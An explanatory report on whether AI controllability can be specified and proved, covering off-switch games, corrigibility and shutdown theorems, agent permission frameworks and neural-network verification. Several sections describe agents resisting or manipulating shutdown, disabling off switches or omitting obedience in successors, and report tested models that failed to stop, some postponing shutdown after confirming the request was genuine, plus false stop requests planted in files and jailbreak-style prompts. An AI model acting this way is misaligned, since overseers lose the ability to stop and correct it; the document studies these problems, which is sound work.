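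There are no results yet from a complete Scientist AI system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 with $40 million to build one, and work was still under way in November 2026. The proposal is detailed and seriously argued, but an authority could not yet specify what would count as a conforming system.

### Systems built from separate parts

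Another possibility is to divide the AI into parts that people can inspect one at a time. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), each part has a contract that states what it may assume about the others and what it must guarantee. A car's camera system might guarantee to measure the distance to an obstacle within 1 metre, and the brakes, assuming this, might guarantee to stop in time. Engineers can check each contract separately and then show that the guarantees together prevent a collision. However, if the camera system is a neural network, nobody knows how to establish its guarantee.

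Designers can use two different camera systems, so that one may detect an obstacle the other misses. If each misses an obstacle once in 10,000 cases and their mistakes are independent, multiplying the two rates gives one case in 100 million where both miss it. But some scenes are hard for any system. If a tenth of each system's misses come from scenes that defeat both, both will miss the obstacle in about one case in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying the rates naive, since no feasible test can confirm that the mistakes are independent.

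One proposal borrows from nuclear power stations, which have one system to run the plant, another to keep it within limits and a third to shut it down. Only the shutdown system has to be reliable enough to guarantee safety, while the other two make sure it seldom has to act. In a self-driving car, varied AI parts could likewise reduce the number of emergency stops, and a conventional brake would provide the guarantee. The design is sensible, but an authority would mostly be certifying its runtime assurance. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot, in which one network reads the question, works out an answer and writes it.

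### General AI that people use only as a tool

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead of autonomous general systems. It defines Tool AI as AI that people can control with the degree of assurance its risk tier requires. This definition describes a result and does not list design features, so an inspector cannot check a system's design against it. An authority would have to turn it into restrictions, such as a ban on carrying out long tasks without a person's approval.

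Such restrictions are realistic for narrow tools. An inspector could easily confirm that AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. For a general system, the inspector could confirm that a person must approve each step, but not that the person understands what they are approving. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely.

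### Reference architectures for AI agents

In 2026, several groups published designs for the software around AI agents. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) divides this software into a part that decides what an agent may do and a part that runs the approved work. An agent that passes a task to another agent may pass on no more authority than it has, and must leave a record that leads back to the original request. An inspector could check whether a system follows both rules. But an agent allowed to spend £500 could authorise three others to spend £500 each without breaking the first rule, so the software would also have to track the total. The document is version 0.8 of a draft, with nine further specifications planned, and Sharma and Shah call it a research and architecture proposal.

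*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a smaller area in more detail. Its conformance profile, EBL-Core, specifies when an agent may carry out a single action. Suppose an agent is about to pay a plumber £240. The software checks the final payment, including the account number, against the user's recorded request, two sets of rules and the required evidence. If everything is in order, it can issue a permission that works once, for that payment only, and does not apply if the account number changes.

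Wu and colleagues also built a small version for financial transfers. It gave the specified result in all 34 fixed test cases and in 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission produced exactly one payment. This is useful evidence that software can follow the profile, although the researchers say it doesn't show the system is ready for real use. They also say conformity doesn't establish that the recorded request is what the person meant, that the evidence is true, or that the agent has no other way to pay. For example, a conforming system may pay the plumber's invoice even if it is forged.

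### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to a company's AI management system, which is how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, monitors its work and corrects problems. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) stress in *CEDAR-42001* that conforming to the standard does not certify that any AI product is safe or secure. The standard also doesn't prescribe an architecture for AI products.

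The researchers divided the standard into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented company that runs autonomous vehicles. They found that 89.9 per cent of the audit results conformed to the standard, but only 34.3 per cent of those met their definition of high assurance. Under other definitions, the figure ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent. Because the researchers invented both the company and the scoring, the results illustrate how a company could pass an audit with weak practices, but are little evidence of how many real companies do.

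Surve and colleagues also looked at an accident in October 2023, when another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over, as it was programmed to, with the pedestrian still underneath. An auditor could check whether a company had a procedure for reviewing such manoeuvres, but somebody would still have to study the car's software to find out that this one was dangerous.

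### The same design after different training

A standard for the AI itself would also have to cover training, because a network's structure alone does not determine how it behaves. *Social Priors* (2026) trained copies of one open model, Qwen3-32B, on different descriptions of the world and found that descriptions of AI users affected how much the models trusted and cooperated.

Even a complete recipe of data and training methods may not determine the resulting model, because training usually involves random choices. *Social Priors* averages results over three training runs partly for this reason. An authority that approved a recipe would be approving every model it might produce. If one run in 1,000 produced a dangerous model and companies did 500 runs, the chance of at least one dangerous model would be about 39 per cent. The authority would also have to examine each finished model, and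 would again depend on tests that the model might recognise.

The standard would also have to cover permissions, as Brinsa's proposal for approving models does. The standard would specify which files, accounts and tools the model may use, how much it may spend and who can change these limits. Permissions are the easiest part to write and inspect, because ordinary software enforces them. An authority could adopt a standard for permissions now, and add requirements for data and training once researchers know which of their features make a model safe.

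## What a proof of controllability would have to state

An authority could go beyond permissions and require a proof that people can control the system. Somebody would first have to decide what the proof should establish, because control engineers, standards bodies and AI safety researchers mean different things by "controllable".

### Three meanings of "controllable"

In control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. A car in an empty car park is controllable in this sense, because a driver can get it from any position to any other.

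ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) is largely about how a person or another machine can step in. It covers whether an outsider can observe the system's state, how control passes from one to the other, and what resources the transfer uses. Under a 2022 draft on the AI Standards Hub website, transfers should be easy to carry out in a reasonable time and should be tested to see whether they work.

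AI safety researchers usually ask whether the system would resist correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They expect a rational agent to resist by default, because almost any goal it has will be harder to achieve once people have switched it off.

A proof of one of these properties does not establish the others. If a clever user can steer a chatbot to any output, it is controllable in the control engineer's sense, but those outputs include instructions for a weapon. An operator can stop a factory robot that has a reliable power switch, even if nobody can steer its arm accurately. An AI agent that does not resist shutdown may still be running on a computer whose off switch is broken.

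Some systems are easy to control because they cannot interfere with being shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which does not know that people can shut it down and could not stop them. The difficult cases are agents that know about the off switch and can interfere with its use.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, 2016) analyses the simplest such case, a small version of Russell's assistance game. A robot has an action in mind. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer. Deferring means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure whether the action would.

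Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action will gain the human 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that it will lose her 20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes will allow the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.

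If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off only if *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. The limit changes with the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
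| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

A robot that is certain of the 10 points gains nothing by deferring to a faultless human and loses by deferring to anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot facing an imperfect human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain would defer so readily that it would be too inefficient to be useful.

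When the robot distrusts the human, its behaviour also depends on how confident it is. At 60 per cent confidence it switches itself off, which is harmless, but at 90 per cent it acts without asking. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong will also bypass the human.

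The main theorem is that deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. The theorem assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the human, and that it treats her decision as evidence about what benefits her. Training a language model doesn't guarantee that these assumptions hold. The resulting model may have some other goal, or be far more confident than it should be.

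The game also has only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. To certify a trained model using this theorem, a developer would have to prove that the model meets all these assumptions, which looks at least as hard as proving directly that it accepts shutdown.

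### Writing a goal that includes shutdown

Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty. They listed five requirements: the agent should shut down when people press a button, not prevent them from pressing it, not cause them to press it, build only successors that also obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that people will press the button. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent expects 7 on average, so it would gain by giving up 1 point to keep people away from the button, which would leave it with 9. If shutting down earns 16 points, the agent expects 13 and would gain by getting people to press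 the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues therefore studied a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward to match what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. They proved that such an agent shuts down on command and will not give up any reward to change the chance of a press.

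They also proved that it will not give up anything to keep its successors obedient. For example, when it writes software to run heavy machinery, it will leave out the code that responds to the button if doing so saves any effort.

The agent may also press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, its expected score under the method is 10, because the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit to doing damage whenever it got a bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

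*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that meet all five requirements and a sixth. It also mentions a case in which an agent provably meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like. An examiner could therefore check a valid proof that an agent meets every requirement and still certify an agent that is hard to correct.

Even "shut down" needs a definition. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is putting up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first could take days, and part of the agent would have to keep running until then.

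### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues considered agents that maximise a numerical score. Thornley proves similar results for a wider class of agents. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome in which it is pressed will reliably try to cause a press.

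The conditions sound harmless. For instance, the agent's preferences must be consistent, and it must plan by predicting its own later choices. It must also be indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button, and care only about what happens as a result.

Thornley's other theorems suggest that an agent able to tell good outcomes from bad ones well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Patience is valuable in an agent that works on long projects, so a developer may have to choose between a more useful agent and one that is easier to shut down.

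Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theorems show much about catastrophe. An agent may prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop when asked, just as a dog that wants to eat something may drop it on command. A request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong. This is a good objection to using the theorems to predict catastrophe, but it does not help a developer who has to prove that a system will stop. The developer would need to show that the model gives enough weight to the request, and the theorems at least identify conditions that the model must violate.

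One way around the theorems is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with small agents that collect coins on a grid. Suppose a game ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while an agent trained to have no preference presses it about half the time.

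Thorstad objects that the new agents give up coins, and that a game could be designed to make this loss arbitrarily large. An examiner might instead doubt that an agent that delays its own shutdown half the time is under control. The hope is that an agent with no preference about when it shuts down would not go to any trouble to stay on, but success on small grids is weak evidence that a large language model would behave this way.

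### Nayebi's five goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate goals, from highest to lowest priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. Each goal has a numerical weight, and the gaps between the weights stop the task from outweighing the safety goals.

In a simplified version with two goals, the task is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the agent gains *w* points by waiting for approval and loses *w* by acting without it. Compared with waiting, acting without approval gains at most 20 points on the task but loses 2*w* points, so the agent will always wait if *w* is above 10. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025)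 goes further and argues that the penalty for evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than anything the task can offer.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent is to wait for approval, leave the switch working and tell the truth. If the agent has learned the goals imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the largest error over every possible history. But a developer who tests a trained model measures its errors on a sample, and these may all be tiny even if the model is badly wrong about one rare situation.

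Nayebi's theorem for many decisions has a more restrictive condition. Let *γ* be the weight the agent gives a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires several safety margins to exceed 2*Sγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *S* is the sum of the weights on the safety goals plus the most that the task can contribute. One of these margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while *S* is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8*γ*/(1 − *γ*) is less than 1, so *γ* must be below 1/9.

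Such an agent would give an immediate reward more than three billion times the weight of one ten steps away. It would be useless for a task that takes a day, so the theorem as it stands covers only an extreme case of the trade-off between patience and control that Thornley describes.

Nayebi's main results are theorems, and the paper does not test them on a real model. Nayebi suggests quantities that a developer could measure in a language model, such as the probability it gives to a "stop" token, and treats measuring them accurately as an ordinary machine-learning problem. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, because it will carry out harmful actions if its overseers approve them.

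### What current models do when asked to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven real models in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and collected 63,000 responses. Each model could check whether a request carried the authorised operator's signature.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, the rate was 1.4 per cent. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and still did not stop. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because it had finished its repair but had not yet submitted it.

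The wording of the request also affected compliance. In the developers' sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain instructions to stop, about three times its overall failure rate in those sessions.

In earlier runs, the models had no way to check who had sent a request. The researchers also hid false requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response to these was to carry on.

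| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a false request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

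The failure rates in the table are for Terminal-Bench 2. Without a signature check, the models that stopped most reliably for real requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. A proof that a system stops whenever anyone asks would therefore also prove that any attacker can stop it. The specification has to state who has the authority to stop the system and how the system recognises them.

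Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, want a broader property, which is that people can interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a system while it runs, and that it works normally when they don't. The researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5.2 a set of 900 risky tasks with restrictions attached, and it went ahead with the restricted behaviour in 63 per cent of them. Two sets of publicly available safeguards reduced this only to 58 and 59 per cent. Many of the tasks came from prompts designed to get round safety training, so the figures partly measure how easily the agent agrees to do harm, as well as whether it ignores a command.

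### A draft specification

Suppose an authority wanted to write a specification of controllability for an AI agent that runs on a company's servers. It might begin with these clauses:

1. Within one second of a stop request signed by a named operator, every process the agent has started, including any copy of itself, stops or enters a listed safe state.
2. A stop request without a valid signature has no effect.
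3. The agent never changes the stop program, the list of operators or the record of requests.
4. The agent never manipulates the operators' decisions about whether to stop it.

Clauses 1 to 3 describe events on machines. Ordinary software outside the network could enforce them whether or not the agent cooperated, and a proof would need to cover only that software and the computers it runs on.

Clause 4 is much harder. An agent influences an operator's decision whether it truthfully warns her that stopping now will lose a day's work or invents the loss. Nayebi's truthfulness goal would rule out the invention, at least for messages in a simple formal language. But an agent can also mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them, and nobody has a mathematical description of people that reliably separates advice from manipulation. A certificate for clauses 1 to 3 would still be worth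 having because it would show that the stop request works, though it would not show that the operators would know when to send one.

### Proving that a system cannot reach a dangerous state

For safety, it is often more useful to ask which states no permitted input can produce than to ask, as a control engineer would, which states the inputs can produce. A reachability certificate is a record that lets someone check the answer.

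Suppose the temperature in a tank is *x* degrees away from its target. Each minute, the controller reduces the difference to 0.8*x*, and a disturbance then changes it by at most 1 degree. If the difference starts at 5 degrees or less, a minute later it is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 degrees, and the same calculation applies to every later minute. The range from −5 to 5 is the certificate. An examiner only has to check one step to conclude that the temperature will never be more than 5 degrees off.

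In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) propose applying control theory to generative models, which produce text, images and other data. They describe a model as a set of nested systems, from the processing of individual tokens up to its exchanges with the outside world. At each level, a controller could measure what the model is doing and correct it during use, without retraining. They supply working code for every level. However, like runtime assurance, this works only where a computer can measure the harm, which it often cannot do for a chatbot's text.

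Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, do not look inside the model. They estimate from samples which outputs it can reach. Suppose a tester sorts outputs into *N* kinds and wants to see every kind that has a probability of at least *p*. To be confident of this with probability 1 − *δ*, the tester needs at least

log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)

samples, and never fewer than *N*. With two kinds of output, safe and unsafe, a *p* of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, that is 368 samples. The result holds for any model, whatever its design. For a *p* of one in 100 million, the tester would need about 369 million samples.

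A second theorem extends the method to many starting prompts, to find which outputs a user can obtain from nearly all of them. Cheng and colleagues used it to test whether users could make language models write with a chosen degree of formality. After five rounds of feedback, none of three small models could produce the full range of formality. When the first prompt included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could produce the full range, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Image models did badly at simple counting. When they were asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best model was typically off by about 3.5.

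This is useful evidence about how well people can steer a model, but it is not a proof of safety. The guarantee does not cover outputs with a probability below *p*, and it applies only to the kinds of input that the tester sampled, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether control is undecidable

Some computer scientists think a proof of control is impossible in principle for a sufficiently capable system. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, because it could run any program, and no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm people.

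The argument depends on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. It would run forever if the answer was "it stops" and stop if the answer was "it runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

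Nayebi uses this result to prove a similar one about corrigibility. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that does nothing but run *P* and, if *P* stops, disable its own off switch. This agent will misbehave if and only if *P* stops, so a procedure that could tell, for every agent, whether it would ever misbehave would solve the halting problem.

This is correct, but an authority does not need such a procedure. It can accept only systems that come with a valid proof, as in proof-carrying code. It would then reject some safe agents, including some whose program *P* never stops but whose developers cannot prove it. It could still accept the payment program from the refund example, because proving its daily limit does not require solving the halting problem. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to limit themselves to kinds of agent that a procedure can check. Developers might well not do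 so voluntarily, but they would have to if the law required a proof before sale.

Nayebi prefers to check behaviour over a fixed number of steps, and proves that this is practical. A check based on sampling can still miss rare failures. Suppose an agent draws one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely numbers and disables its off switch only if it draws a particular one. No realistic number of trial runs would reveal this, so sampling could support a limit on the probability of failure but could not show that it is zero. The agent might also disable the switch only after the last step that the examiner checks.

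The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues is stronger when applied to a system that can write and run new code, because approving the original program achieves little if it can then run any other. Either the proof would have to hold whatever code the agent ran, as the payment program's limits do, or the computer would have to block any new code that lacked its own proof. The halting problem does not rule out either approach. Trained networks are hard to verify because of the amount of computation a proof would take. The halting problem is not the obstacle there, because a network of fixed size always finishes computing its next output after a known number of steps.

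## Whether properties of trained neural networks can be proved

A trained network is an exact mathematical function, so a computer can in principle prove a statement about every possible output. Researchers have proved such statements about networks that advise aircraft, label photographs and balance drones, but they have not yet proved that a large language model is safe. The basic method is simple enough to do by hand.

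### A network with two units

A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a number fixed in training, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Much verification research uses the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Consider a network with two such units. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

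*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

Suppose an examiner wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation is to calculate the range of possible values at each layer of the network. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, when in fact one of them is 0 whenever the other is positive.

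Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1.

The number of cases makes splitting difficult. Each unit whose total could be positive or negative has two cases, so *n* such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Ten units can have 1,024, and 300 units can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

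Modern tools put off splitting by using straight lines instead of ranges. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel. This proves the claim without any cases. But the line fits badly in places: when the two inputs are equal, *y* is 0 and the line still allows 1. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and the tool has to split some of the units after all.

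### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could typically handle only networks with 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then presented Reluplex, a method that could verify networks with 300 units. It first solves an easier problem that ignores the ReLU constraints, then repairs the units that violate them. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it several times. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

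Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also be a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each condition in the puzzle says that at least one of three statements is true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can check the condition by computing

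1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)),

which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all *n* conditions, so it can output *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who can prove that the network never outputs *n* has proved that the puzzle is unsolvable.

An examiner can always check a counterexample easily by running the network on it, but a proof that no counterexample exists may be far too long to write down. This difficulty applies to the worst networks, which people rarely train. Even when the organisers of a 2026 competition built 100 networks from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, four tools solved them all.

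Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was difficult to store on certified aircraft hardware, so engineers replaced the table with 45 networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks also have to be right in encounters that were not simulated.

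| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (low is good) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead in a stated range of encounters, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
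| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that engineers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Another property was poorly specified. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, and it failed for 35 networks. The engineers judged this acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

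None of these results proves that the aircraft will not collide, because that depends on how the aircraft moves after it receives the advice and on what the network advises next. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. A separate annual competition, described in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026), now tests tools on networks together with the machines those networks control.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

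The main competition for verifying neural networks in isolation, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

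The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The aircraft checks that took Reluplex days are now routine.

| Problem set | Largest network, in parameters | Time per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
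| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The tiny sentence classifiers inflate the overall success rate, since they account for almost a third of the problems. The table also shows that size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 1,800 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel of a photograph change, so most units cannot switch between positive and negative and need no split. The transformers use more complicated functions than the ReLU, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed the easy ones.

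Most of the image properties are local robustness properties. A network is locally robust on a particular photograph if it gives the photograph the same label when no pixel changes by more than a certain amount, such as one shade out of 255. Other problem sets test whether a network's prediction always rises when a certain input rises, or whether its plan for a power grid stays close to the grid's limits. Somebody who runs a grid would want such properties. But a robustness proof for one photograph does not cover a different one. An authority that wanted assurance about all photographs would first have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show, for example, a cat.

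Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but they lose some accuracy. In one set of problems, a network trained this way labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove robustness to pixel changes of two shades in 255 for only 66 per cent. For a network trained to withstand changes of eight shades, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Even on such networks, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of the 60 problems that the organisers selected.

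A more radical approach builds the guarantee into the network's structure. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) design image classifiers whose outputs can never change by more than their inputs do. If "cat" outscores "dog" by 2 points, a change to the image of size less than 1 moves each score by less than 1, so "cat" still scores higher. The proof takes little more computation than running the network once, and the method works for networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. A regulator could check that a network has this structure, so this is one of the few cases in which an approved design for the AI itself would come with a proof.

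This approach probably won't carry over to language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such limits measure distance between the numbers that represent words, not between texts, and that they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that many tasks require. "Delete the files" and "do not delete the files" differ by two words, but a good assistant must respond to them in opposite ways.

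### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for these bugs using networks trained to fail on 206 secret inputs that ordinary attacks would miss. Any verifier that "proved" such a network correct had to be wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Some of these were faulty counterexamples, which would only inconvenience an examiner. False proofs are more dangerous, and the competition cannot reliably count them. When tools give different results, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample, so a false proof counts as correct if nobody finds one.

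On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. On the CIFAR-100 images, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The scores can't show which, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed most of the networks' known failures when it put the transformer set together. The team warns that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

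A proof certificate would settle whether a verifier's result is correct, since a small trusted program could check it, as in proof-carrying code. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such certificates a longer-term goal. The need for them is growing because AI can now write verifiers. Claude Code, an AI programming agent, wrote the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months under the direction of two researchers, and the tool solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. With certificates, an authority could review a single checker instead of every verifier that AI can produce, which it could hardly do.

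Rounding is a further difficulty. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds each result. The errors are tiny, but they may invalidate a proof that holds by a tiny margin. Katz and colleagues kept track of the rounding error in Reluplex but said that this did not guarantee correct answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this by verifying the code that runs the network, and supplies 912 test programs with known answers.

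### Certificates for learned controllers

A proof about a machine controlled by a neural network has to cover a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Engineers write such proofs using a certificate function, which gives every state of the machine a score. For the tank in the earlier example, whose temperature is *x* degrees from its target, the score could be the absolute value of *x*, which is itself a small network, ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

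A barrier function gives each state a score, which is used to show that the machine never leaves a safe region. The examiner checks that every state with a score up to some limit is safe and is followed by a state that is also within the limit. If differences of up to 5 degrees are safe, the tank passes with a limit of 5, by the earlier calculation.

A Lyapunov function is a score that keeps falling, which shows that the machine settles down. Each minute, the tank's controller cuts the difference *x* to 0.8*x*, and a disturbance adds at most 1 degree. If the tank starts 10 degrees off, its next score is at most 0.8 × 10 + 1 = 9. The score |*x*| falls whenever it is above 5, because 0.8|*x*| + 1 is then less than |*x*|, so the temperature moves towards the safe band from any distance.

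Nobody can guess a suitable score for a drone by looking at the equations, so researchers train a network to produce one, often along with the controller. A verifier then checks the conditions for every state in a chosen region. When the check fails, the counterexample shows where more training might help. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because an unsuitable score fails the check.

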